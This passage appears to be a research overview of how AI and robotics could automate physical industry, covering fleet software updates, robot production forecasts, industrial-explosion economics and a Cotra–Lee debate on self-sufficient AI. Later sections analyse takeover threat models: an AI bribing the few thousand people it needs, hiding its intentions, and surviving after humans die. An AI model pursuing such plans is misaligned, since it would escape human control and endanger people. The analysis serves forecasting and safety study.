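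AlphaEvolve found unnecessary parts in an arithmetic circuit, and Google included the simpler design in an upcoming chip after its engineers had checked it. The system also sped up a calculation used to train Gemini, the family of models it is built on, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. This is a small example of AI improving its own production. In December 2025 Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who had led the AlphaChip work, launched a company called Ricursive Intelligence to automate much more of chip design.

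Robots have begun to benefit in a similar way. According to Infobae, DeepMind used its language model Gemini 4 Argon to generate thousands of simulations for Gemini Robotics 2.5 and to help investigate why tasks failed. A better model can reach a machine overnight, much sooner than a better chip, which has to be manufactured and installed.

### How updates move control

A series of improvements can take control of a factory away from the people who work there. In a hypothetical case, a factory buys 100 robots and tests their software for six months. The staff learn that the robots slow down on wet floors and drop shiny parts in the afternoon sun, so an operator closes the blinds at three.

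In March the supplier sends version 2, and the robots drop fewer parts with it. By the next morning all 100 robots are running it, so the six months of tests were done on software that is no longer in use. The staff's knowledge is also out of date, because they no longer need to close the blinds and don't yet know what version 2 does badly.

If updates are frequent, the staff may never find out. Suppose the supplier sends a new version every week to 100 robots that run day and night. Together they work 16,800 hours a week. A week without a dangerous fault shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that such faults happen less than once in 5,600 robot-hours, so the fleet could still have one every 56 hours. A year without a fault on one version would rule out a rate higher than about one every four months across the fleet. Evidence from earlier versions helps if an update changes little, but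 retraining a learned model can change its behaviour in situations nobody expected.

Going back to an earlier version also becomes harder. By version 6, the newest grippers don't work with version 1, and the supplier has stopped fixing the old version's security holes. The factory can still legally refuse an update, but its robots then become easier to hack and harder to repair.

The robots accept any software that carries the supplier's digital signature. Whoever can issue a signed update can remotely change every robot in this factory and in every other factory the supplier serves. If an AI system wrote, tested and signed the updates, it would have this power even if it had no robots of its own.

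Companies already update some fleets remotely. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million American cars to change their driver-assistance software, and sent most of them the change over the internet. Waymo also updated its cars remotely to fix a fault in how they responded to school buses, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that cars continued to pass its stopped buses illegally after an update. Factory robots may have even less software on board to update, because the models that control them can run on servers. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* describes a system (2026) that runs the models for up to 64 robots on one server, so replacing a model there could change dozens of robots together. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, according to UA.News, so Google could change it without installing anything at the factory.

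A faulty update can spread as quickly as a good one. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many computers could no longer start properly, and technicians had to repair them one by one. AI played no part in the incident. The repair was possible because enough people could reach the machines and knew what to do.

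### Who approves a change

People still approve most of these changes, but the care they take varies widely. In chemical plants and refineries, a named engineer usually has to authorise a change to control code, and the checks are strictest for safety systems. Chip designers verify a circuit before a factory makes it, because a mistake can cost millions of dollars and waste months of work. In the Siemens trial, Zhu and colleagues reviewed every recorded demonstration, threw out the faulty ones and required a success rate of at least 70 per cent before moving to a harder version of the task.

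The supplier's staff usually approve fleet updates and decide when to release them, and many customers simply accept them. A learned controller that keeps training while it runs is harder to approve because there is no separate new version to inspect. Lawmakers have begun to address this problem, and developers usually avoid it by stopping the training before they install the controller.

As AI writes more of the code, human approval may also become less thorough. Binder says that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. If industrial programmers do the same, an engineer who can check 200 lines an hour will need 50 hours to review 10,000 lines that a model wrote in an afternoon. She will probably rely on automatic tests instead. These can be safer than review by a tired person if people understand the tests and decide what they should cover. Google's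 engineers kept some understanding of the code when they used AlphaEvolve to improve how the company assigns work to its computers. They chose its solution over a neural network partly because it was a short piece of code that they could read and correct.

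## How fast robots could build more robots

A robot that could replace a bearing in a pump could probably also help to build another robot. At first, people would have to build nearly all the robots, and their factories and suppliers would limit the pace. The speed of growth is usually measured by doubling time, the time a quantity such as the number of robots takes to double. If the number doubles every year, 1,000 robots become about a million in ten years, but if it doubles every eight years, they become fewer than 2,400 in the same period.

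### Production with human workers

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimated how many robots of five types the world made in 2025 and how quickly yearly output had been doubling since 2022. The report was written for Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
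| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |

If the trend in humanoid production continued, companies would make about 75 million in 2031. But Denain and Rivière consider the trend unreliable, because it is much easier to double production from a few hundred than from half a million. In addition, most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing rather than work, so current sales are weak evidence of how many a factory manager would buy. The trend for four-legged robots is a better guide, since customers already use them for inspection and security.

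If humanoids became good enough to do most manual jobs, demand would be enormous, but manufacturers would first need factories to build them in. Building a new factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months, or 6 to 9 if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, although converting an existing car plant can take as little as 6 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require floor space equal to about 20 of Tesla's largest factories.

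The supply of parts is the other limit on how fast robots can be built. The world already makes far more cameras, batteries and bearings than robots could use for years. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. A simple humanoid needs about six planetary reducers, and suppliers make about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids. The supply of a second type, the cycloidal reducer, limits production to the same number. The real limit is lower because other industries also buy these parts. Robots with more dexterous hands would also need more reducers each. But suppliers can expand production, because making reducers doesn't require the extreme precision or clean rooms of a chip factory.

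To estimate how quickly robot production could grow, Denain and Rivière looked at sudden rises in demand such as those of the Second World War and the war in Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, the annual growth factor of output rose to 1.4 to 2.2 times its previous level. American fighter plane production, for example, went from growing 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold. They then imagined a jump in demand for robots at the end of 2027, with humanoid production at 200,000 a year and doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. A similar acceleration would raise growth to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold a year, and production to roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

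Their estimate based on factories and parts is lower, because companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity. They think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible if reducer production expands quickly. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck.

These figures assume that human engineers, managers and factory workers do all the work. Denain and Rivière deliberately leave out robots that build robots, which they expect to matter only after the first few waves of production. Their staffing figures help explain why. The factories for 10 million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 construction workers and then 40,000 to 120,000 staff. Robots that took over all those jobs would save fairly little labour, and manufacturers would still be short of reducers. To remove the limits on production, robots would also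 have to work for the suppliers and in the mines, steelworks and power stations those suppliers depend on.

### From human workers to robot factories

An industrial explosion is very fast growth in physical production once machines can build more machines with little or no human labour. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) is a rough research note for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It divides an industrial explosion into three stages.

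In the first stage, AI directs human workers. A mechanic might wear a camera and an earpiece and get step-by-step instructions from software. This stage needs better AI but not better robots, so it could begin early. In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and robot factories together make everything needed for more robot factories. No single robot has to copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build larger objects. Small machines could copy themselves faster, much as bacteria multiply faster than mammals, but nobody has built such a system.

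Davidson and Hadshar think the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three factors:

- Workers could become about twice as productive if AI coached them to the level of the best people in their jobs. Studies of mostly manual jobs suggest that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Firms could become about three times as productive if AI managed them as well as the best firms.
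- The number of manual workers could double as people moved out of office jobs that AI had taken over.

The product is 12, which they round to 10. Even 10 is probably too high. The best firms are good partly because they employ good workers, so multiplying the first two factors may count some of the gain twice. In much of the world, most people already do manual work, so moving office workers into it would not double the manual workforce. Coaching also doesn't make machines run faster, so a well-coached machinist still has to wait for the lathe to finish its cut.

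For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long robots would take to double in number with today's physical technology and unlimited AI to control them. One method compares factories' yearly output with their value. A factory worth $1 billion that makes $1 billion of equipment a year could pay for a copy of itself in one year. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note gives both figures in billions, an obvious slip), so doubling would take about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could make this two to four times faster, reducing the doubling time to a year or less.

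Their other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid would earn back the cost of building it. The simplest version gives about five months, and several corrections lengthen this to about a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses similar reasoning. If a robot replaced a worker on $50,000 a year and brought in five times that amount, its owner could soon afford another, so the number of robots might double within months. But this shows only that the owner would have the money. If every reducer is already in a robot, extra money raises the price of reducers before it produces more robots.

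Davidson and Hadshar's note gives inconsistent estimates of the initial doubling time, which is around a year in the main text but likely "a few years" in an appendix. Over ten years, doubling every year would increase the number of robots about a thousandfold, while doubling every three years would increase it only about tenfold. For comparison, Davidson and Hadshar say the world's robots most recently took six years to double.

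Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as companies learn to make robots more cheaply. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, they estimate that the number of robots will double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. Robots would then multiply 512-fold in just over five years. The pattern would have to stop at some point, because otherwise the number of robots would become infinite after six years. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Their most aggressive extrapolation gives a doubling time of less than a second, which shows how unreliable such extrapolations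 become.

### Binder's input-output estimate

Davidson and Hadshar's factory calculation counts the equipment inside factories but not the mines and power stations that supply them. Binder includes the whole supply chain by using input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. The American tables Binder uses cover 402 industries in 2017. Other tables show how much equipment and how many buildings each industry has.

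These figures limit how fast an economy can grow. Steelworks need machines, and machine makers need steel. If the economy expands its steelworks faster than its machine shops, it ends up with steel that nobody can use. But in one particular mix of industries, everything can grow at the same rate and nothing is left over. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this rate, which is the fastest the economy can sustain. For every product, the following must hold:

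output = materials that industries use up + replacements for worn-out equipment + (growth rate × equipment that industries hold)

Binder assumes that robots and AI do all the work and that every industry otherwise keeps its 2017 methods. He finds that such an economy could double its output about once a year. Its mix of industries would be very different from today's. According to his technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), construction would rise from about 5 per cent of output to 20 per cent, and machinery from about 1 per cent to 17 per cent.

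The series adds the main costs and delays one at a time. The doubling times below follow from its growth rates. The first column of figures assumes plants keep their current working hours, and the second assumes they run day and night with normal stops for maintenance.

| What the calculation includes | Current hours | Day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free robots and AI | 14 months | 10 months |
| Robots and computers at estimated cost | 15 months | 11 months |
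| Dearer mining and energy | 16 months | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 18 months | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 36 months | 26 months |

The cost of robots has little effect on the doubling time, because robots would be a small part of the equipment in such an economy. Consumption has the largest effect. In his article, Binder says that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, but this figure seems to leave out some of the delays and costs in the table.

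### A one-sector version

The arithmetic is easier to follow in an imaginary economy with one industry, which makes a single product that serves as both material and equipment. Its growth rate is

g = s(1 − a)/k − d

where

- g is the growth rate per year;
- s is the share of output reinvested, after subtracting materials;
- a is the amount of material used up per unit of output;
- k is the amount of equipment needed per unit of yearly output;
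- d is the share of the equipment that wears out each year.

The doubling time in years is about 0.69 divided by g.

With the invented values a = 0.5, k = 0.6 and d = 0.08, an economy that makes $1,000 billion of goods a year needs equipment worth $600 billion and uses up $500 billion of the goods as materials. If it reinvests all of the other $500 billion (s = 1), it spends $48 billion replacing worn-out equipment and $452 billion adding more. The equipment grows at a rate of 75 per cent a year and doubles in about 11 months.

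If people consume half of the $500 billion, so that s = 0.5, only $250 billion is left to reinvest. Replacing worn-out equipment still takes $48 billion, so the economy adds $202 billion and doubles in about 25 months. Halving reinvestment more than doubles the time because equipment wears out just as fast. If the economy reinvested only a fifth, it would take eight years to double.

The formula leaves out labour because it counts robots as equipment. In today's economy, a company that doubled its machines would soon run out of people to operate them. Binder says this is why we consume about four-fifths of what we produce, and why most of what we reinvest only replaces things that have worn out.

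The formula can also include delays. If new equipment takes L years to start work, the first term shrinks by a factor of e^(−gL), because equipment that starts work today was built with the smaller capacity the economy had L years ago. With full reinvestment and the same invented values, a six-month delay lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 15, and a two-year delay lengthens it to 24.

### The first few years

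Today's economies could not start at this speed because they make too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition from the present American economy, keeping people's consumption at its current level. Machinery output doubles within months because it starts so small. Electricity and other utilities grow most slowly of the important industries because they are already large and need a lot of equipment. At current working hours and with no construction delays, they take 4.3 years to double, 1.9 more to double again and 1.5 more to double a third time.

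In a faster version where plants run day and night, the number of robots passes 20 million after about four years and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder finds this broadly similar to Denain and Rivière's estimate that companies might make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030. The comparison supports only the first few years of his projection, because Denain and Rivière did not study what happens once robots expand the rest of the economy.

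### Would anything slow it down?

Some tasks may resist automation, perhaps because they need a delicate touch or because the law requires a human signature. Binder replies that people freed from all other tasks could do these. If an economy has 100 million workers and one task in 20 still needs a person, about 5 million of them do those tasks today. Once robots take over the rest, all 100 million can do them, so output can grow 20-fold before the economy runs short of workers. At one doubling a year, this would take a little over four years, and Binder expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

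The argument depends heavily on the fraction of tasks that still need people. If it were one in four, output could grow only fourfold before it hit the same limit. The argument also assumes that people can change jobs quickly. An accountant can't become a high-voltage electrician in a month, and if electricians are what's scarce, millions of spare accountants won't help much.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that growth can become ten times faster only if machines fully automate either production or research, because otherwise work that only people can do holds the economy back. This conclusion and Binder's could both be right, though they seem opposed, because the paper describes long-run growth and Binder describes a temporary burst. The burst would still be enormous, since an economy growing at 3 per cent a year takes about a century to grow 20-fold.

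Physical work could also lag far behind office work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example with one cognitive and one physical task, in which output is the square root of the two multiplied together, so a hundredfold increase in cognitive work alone raises output only tenfold. Computers automate the cognitive task after about 11 years and the physical task after 92. The gap is this long because the example assumes that the physical task needs about ten million times as much computing and that computing grows by only about 22 per cent a year. The example illustrates how a physical bottleneck would work, but it isn't evidence that the bottleneck will last 80 years.

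Energy is a more definite limit. Binder expects that an economy several times larger would use up the world's cheap oil, and burning coal instead would badly damage the climate. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, switching to solar power with batteries lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to about 18, before construction delays, and switching to nuclear lengthens it to about 17. The solar figure is too optimistic because it includes only four hours of storage, which Binder agreed was not enough when a reader pointed it out in the comments.

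Metal ores seem less of a problem, because mining is only about 1 per cent of output. Even if it became several times more expensive, most of the economy's effort would still go elsewhere. Iron and aluminium are plentiful, but copper is harder to supply. Miners now dig ore that contains about 0.5 per cent copper, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a tenfold larger economy would have to use ore with only about 0.15 per cent. Mining each tonne of copper would then take about 3.3 times as much equipment, though this estimate probably doesn't hold for even poorer ore. Manufacturers could replace much of the copper in cables and motors with aluminium, though the parts would be somewhat bulkier.

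National tables group products by industry and value them in dollars, so they can hide a shortage of a cheap but essential part, such as reducers. Advanced chips may be another example. A commenter on the series argued that chip factories are so complex and slow to build that extra spending might not expand them quickly enough. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but said he had not studied the problem in detail. Their small share doesn't rule out a bottleneck, because a shortage of a part can stop production even if the part is a tiny share of the cost.

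Permits could slow growth much more than ore supply could. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that approvals take no time and that robots build as fast as the fastest projects on record. In many countries, a new mine or power line takes ten years or more to approve and build. If every piece of equipment in the one-sector economy took ten years to start work, the economy's doubling time would rise from 11 months to about five years, even with free labour and full reinvestment. Binder expects companies to avoid such delays by building in places that let them start sooner, as they would to avoid a ban on robots.

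Binder's main estimate is probably too slow because he holds technology fixed. Factories without people would need no offices, canteens or driver's cabs. Some older methods could also become useful again. A 1947 steelworks employed many more people than a modern one but needed less machinery, which would be an advantage once robots made labour cheap. Binder estimates that changes like these would give a doubling time of four to eight months, using only methods that already exist or once did.

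Another reader asked who would buy all these goods, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Others answered that governments could spend without limit on an arms race or a huge ideological project. Binder similarly expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to keep up with their competitors. Input-output tables can't test that prediction, because it is about politics. In the one-sector economy, reinvesting a fifth of output instead of all of it lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to eight years, a bigger effect than the shortage of any metal.

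All of these objections matter less than Binder's premise that AI will be able to do all the work people do and control robots well enough for physical jobs. Binder accepts in his technical series that economists who predict slow growth may be right if full automation never happens. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but contains "very little about its likelihood". This is fair, because the tables are good evidence that American industry could reproduce itself quickly if labour were unlimited, but they contain no information about when robots will be able to do physical jobs such as changing a bearing.

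### What fast growth would mean for control

Fast growth in the number of robots would not by itself take control away from people, who could still decide what the robots built, see what they were doing and stop them. People could also lose control when growth is slow, as in the invented town that rents its pump optimiser, which lost practical control without adding any robots.

But fast growth would leave people less time to notice and correct mistakes. In a country with 10,000 automated plants and 1,000 inspectors, each inspector would have ten plants and could spend about 22 working days a year on each. If the number of plants doubled every year and the number of inspectors stayed the same, each inspector would have 320 plants after five years and could spend less than a day a year on each. AI could do the inspections instead, but then people would need a way to check the AI.

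Operators would also know little about how new plants behave in a hard winter or after several years of wear. If the number of plants doubled every year, about half of them would be less than a year old. If a design had a hidden fault, companies might have built thousands of copies before the first one failed.

Competition between countries could make it harder to slow down, because a government that feared falling behind would have a strong reason to skip the inspections. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start would have four times the production of its rival. Forethought's podcast summary *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined, and that authoritarian states might have an advantage in such a race.

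Davidson and Hadshar add that a faster industrial explosion could let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many of the ways it might do so require AI to control new physical infrastructure. This danger requires misaligned AI as well as fast growth. Building more factories would not give an AI system the means to act against human wishes if people kept control of them.

The early years would offer the best chance to set limits. Electricity supply would probably take several years to double even under Binder's assumptions, and new power stations, mines and factories are hard to hide. In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, AI plans production but human workers still carry it out, so they could refuse an order that seemed dangerous. However, they might find it hard to recognise a dangerous order if each worker heard only the next instruction through an earpiece.

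## How many people AI systems still need

AI systems currently need many people to run power stations, repair cables and make chips. These people have bargaining power because they can refuse to do the work. If AI systems no longer needed anyone, people would lose that power.

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes self-sufficient AI as a milestone for forecasters. The term means AI systems and their physical infrastructure, including chips, power stations, factories and robots, that could keep making more copies of the AI indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to repair and eventually replace everything they run on. At first they could multiply by making their software more efficient and fitting more copies on the same chips. Later they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from the wafers and build new power stations. They would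 also have to survive rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

An AI system could have all the necessary skills and still not be self-sufficient. Suppose it can control robots well enough to repair any power station, but the stations still employ human mechanics and own no robots. If the mechanics died, the grid might fail before the system could build the robots it needed. Self-sufficiency therefore also depends on how much work owners have handed over to AI systems. Cotra expects them to hand it over quickly, because AI companies and chip makers want faster and cheaper production. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Fast adoption is more plausible for AI companies than for a utility or a mine, which sells most of its output to customers outside that industry and keeps its equipment for decades.

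In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages on the way to an industry that is better off without people. Farming has not reached the first stage, because the harvest would fall to zero if people stopped working, no matter how many tractors they left behind. The figures below are invented and describe an industry that makes 100 units a year when people and AI work together.

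| Stage | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 0 | 90 |
| Adequacy: machines can just about produce something alone | 2 | 60 |
| Parity: losing the AI costs more than losing the people | 40 | 35 |
| Supremacy: people only get in the way | 105 | 10 |

AI systems can be self-sufficient only if they have reached at least adequacy in every industry they depend on. If everyone working in this industry went on strike before AI reached adequacy, all production would stop. At parity, a strike would stop only 60 per cent of it, so people would lose much of their leverage while they were still useful.

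### From the power station to the mine

One of the largest workforces in the AI supply chain provides electricity for data centres. The International Energy Agency (IEA) counted 76 million energy jobs in 2024, including 22.6 million in generating, carrying and storing electricity, according to Balkan Green Energy News. More than half of energy workers have applied technical jobs, such as electrician, pipefitter or power-line worker. The IEA finds that today's AI does little to reduce the need for these workers, because most of their work is manual.

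Most electricity workers keep homes and ordinary factories running. Data centres of all kinds used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and the same share of electricity workers would be about 340,000 people. Data centres probably depend on more workers than that, because a crew has to repair a broken line even if a data centre takes only a little of its power.

Technicians install and maintain the servers, storage and cabling inside data centres, according to Equinix's *How to Speak Like a Data Center Geek* (2025). Equinix's careers page also describes engineers who repair the electrical, cooling and plumbing systems and respond to alarms. In the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) asked operators what they would let a well-trained AI system decide. Only 31 per cent would let it control settings such as cooling temperatures,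 and 16 per cent would let it change the configuration of electrical and mechanical equipment. But more than half had trouble finding qualified staff, which gives them a reason to automate despite their doubts. Outside the data centre, technicians still repair broken optical fibre and replace faulty network modules, according to *Toward Agentic Optical Networks* (2026).

An operator could do without technicians by abandoning hardware that breaks. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers this for data centres in space. Software would move work away from failed hardware, which would stay switched off until the operator replaced the whole unit. The paper finds this acceptable only if failures and upgrades are rare. This approach also shifts work to the factories that make the replacements, where people are still essential.

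Every data centre eventually needs new hardware. The research group AI Impacts estimates that a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, lasts about five to seven years. Operators in the Uptime survey replace their servers sooner, after about 41 months, partly because newer ones perform better.

In chip plants, engineers adjust hundreds of delicate machines and technicians repair them at any hour. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The blogger dnhkng writes in *The Silicon Leash* that ASML depends on more than 5,000 suppliers.

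The raw materials come from mines on several continents, where people operate excavators and repair trucks, even if the trucks drive themselves. The IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025) describes importing regions forming alliances with countries in Africa and Latin America to secure metals for AI infrastructure. Ships carry many of these materials. The shipping association BIMCO (2026) and the International Chamber of Shipping estimate that 2.57 million seafarers operate 85,148 merchant ships, or about 30 per ship. They handle cargo, navigate, and repair engines far from any port.

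Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people in total. Nobody has done a careful count, and the total depends on who is included. An electrician needs food, a doctor and a school for her children, so the total could be many times larger if it includes farmers, doctors and teachers as well as the people who work on the machines.

### Ten years or fifty

In 2026, Cotra and Lee debated in the magazine Asterisk how soon AI could do without all these people. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and she wrote in a January post that it might arrive within five. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

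Lee bases his forecast largely on robots he has reported on. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University in Virginia, where small wheeled robots from the company Starship delivered lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has since grown a lot, but its robots are still uncommon. Lee suspects they needed too much repair and human help for a business with low profit margins.

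He expects the same problem with humanoid robots. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. He thinks it will take 10 to 20 years to go from the first robot with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

Cotra asked Lee whether he would accept a forecast based on production figures if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and output doubled every year. Lee said that manufacturing costs fall predictably but reliability is much harder to forecast. He said Waymo's software already handled 99 per cent of situations correctly ten years ago, and nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent.

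If Cotra is right that the main problem is the software that controls the robots, better AI could make existing designs useful within months. But as Denain and Rivière point out, robots are physical objects, so companies can't copy them like software. Manufacturers would still have to build many new factories to reach Lee's 100 million.

### The last 1 per cent

Even with very capable robots, people might still have to do a few tasks at thousands of separate places. Lee's examples include mining, logging, climbing poles to replace fibre-optic cable and crawling under buildings to connect it. If a robot at a Chilean mine can do 99 per cent of a job, somebody has to be in Chile to do the rest.

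The number of people needed depends partly on how quickly faults must be fixed. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chain has 100,000 sites with 100 workers each, or 10 million people. If robots take on 99 per cent of the work, the rest would occupy one person per site, or 100,000 in total. But if faults can happen at any hour and can't wait, each site needs about five people to cover all the shifts, or 500,000 in total. If faults can wait a day, a travelling crew of five could look after ten sites, and 50,000 people would be enough. Spare pumps and larger stocks of parts would let more faults wait, so owners could greatly reduce the number of people without better robots.

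Lee also doubts that companies will want to remove the last workers. For most jobs, a simple robot bolted to the floor can do 90 per cent of the work more cheaply than a humanoid, as long as a person puts a box of parts next to it. A mine that has cut its staff from 100 to five would save little by replacing the last five. An AI system with the goal of surviving without people would have a different reason to replace them, but someone would first have to let it spend the money.

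Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do these remaining jobs. She compares physical work with mental work, where programmers first automated arithmetic and chess with separate methods. Language models then learned to code, converse and write essays at about the same time, because developers trained them on a wide range of text. She thinks training robots on a wide range of physical tasks could have a similar result. However, developers have far less touch and movement data than text, which weakens the comparison.

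### Tacit knowledge in chip plants

Some of the knowledge that AI would need may be tacit, meaning that people gain it from experience and can't easily write it down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

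Cotra gives two replies. Companies could train AI on this knowledge while the experts are still working, because automating their jobs would be profitable. Future AI might also be able to learn an unfamiliar job as a person would, by reading the textbooks and improving through trial and error.

Lee questioned how profitable automating a plant would be. It would save some salaries, but he assumes that companies have already automated most of the routine work and keep people mainly to fix machines when something goes wrong. Clara Collier, the moderator, pointed out that a shortage of trained workers holds back new plants in the United States. Cotra added that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects from AI companies. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but he suspects they lack expertise, which is the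 hardest part of the work to automate.

In Lee's thought experiment, all the experts disappear at once, but a gradual handover could give AI years to record what they do. Tacit knowledge therefore offers less protection the longer AI works beside the people who have it. Without the experts, learning by trial and error would still be slow. An advanced chip takes about three months to pass through a plant, so a mistake in an early step may not show up for months.

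AI might also become self-sufficient without relying on robots. Cotra thinks a very intelligent system could direct laboratory work to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough clever AI would probably find some solution, but thinks it could take decades. Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, lists 21 technologies that AI would need to sustain itself and suggests that developing them all without human help could take more than a century. This estimate is weak evidence because Yamakawa asked language models to rate how difficult the technologies would be to develop.

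Lee's examples are good evidence that robots usually spread more slowly than their early tests suggest. But human engineers had to solve every problem with those robots. If AI could do most of the engineering, as Cotra expects, past delays would be a poorer guide to how fast robots will spread. Cotra's and Lee's forecasts therefore differ largely because they disagree about how capable AI will become, and counting today's robots can't resolve that disagreement.

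### Why the number matters

AI systems could take control long before they stop needing people entirely. Cotra says that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a few who are coerced or willingly change sides could be enough to support a takeover.

Suppose an AI system offers $1 million to every person it needs. If it needs 20 million people, this costs $20 trillion, and the plan can't stay secret. If it needs 2,000, the cost is $2 billion, which is less than many companies spend on a single data centre. If the job required no rare skills, the system would have to persuade only one in 4 million of the world's 8 billion people.

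The number of people AI systems need also matters if no AI system is hostile. Dockworkers won limits on automation because ports couldn't run for long without them. If 2,000 specialists could keep all AI running, they could stop it by striking, and they could organise a strike more easily than millions of workers could. Everyone else would have lost that power and would rely on the specialists to use it well.

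How easily these people can be replaced therefore matters as much as how many are needed. In Cotra's weaker milestone, a thousand unskilled people keep a population of AI systems going. They wear head cameras and earpieces through which the AI tells them what to do, while millions of robots do most of the physical work. Lee agrees that AI could direct people like this a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of people. He also hopes they would refuse to live that way.

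Earpieces would weaken workers' position even if the number of workers stayed the same. A power company can't easily dismiss a mechanic who has spent ten years learning about its turbines. If software supplies that knowledge through an earpiece, the company can replace her with almost anyone by the next morning. She can still switch off the turbine, but she and her colleagues might not know how to run it without the software.

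But instructions can't replace all skill. In discussing robots, AI Impacts notes that most people have good hands but still find some manual skills hard to learn. A beginner with an earpiece could probably swap out a server on the first day, but would need months of practice to make a sound weld in a steam pipe. The most skilled trades may therefore keep their bargaining power longest.

### Would an AI that killed everyone survive?

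AI Impacts argues that as long as AI needs millions of people, it has a strong reason to keep them alive. It was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very capable AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts says everyone's sudden death would also doom the AI, because power stations would break down without people to repair them and chips would wear out with nobody left to make new ones.

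Even a clever system couldn't be sure it could learn these jobs after killing everyone unless it had practised them first. AI Impacts thinks people would be much more likely to notice an AI practising chip production than one hiding its intentions. The system could instead try to force or persuade the experts to help, but at present there are too many of them, in too many countries.

This protection depends on the system having long-term goals that it must survive to achieve, as AI Impacts assumes. A system that didn't care about its own survival, or wrongly believed it could manage alone, might kill everyone anyway.

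AI's need for people protects them only until it can keep itself running without most of them. It might not need the whole modern economy to do so. If half of all chips failed every three years, 1 per cent would still work after about 20 years, so a system that could run on those would have two decades to learn to make more. Solar panels can last for 25 years or longer. The system would still need robots that could rewire the panels, fetch spare parts and repair one another, and today's robots can't do this reliably. But it could survive with far fewer robots than it would take to replace today's industry. One reader of the AI Impacts post similarly complained that the post overstates the difficulties because it doesn't consider how an AI would try to solve them.

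The protection could also lapse without an AI system doing anything its owners didn't ask for. If companies automate mines, power stations and chip plants to save money, they will test the machines themselves and publish the good results. The system could learn from these results that it no longer needs people.

While AI systems still need human workers, that need protects people only from extinction. Cotra notes that AI systems could take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for essential physical work.

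### What would change their minds

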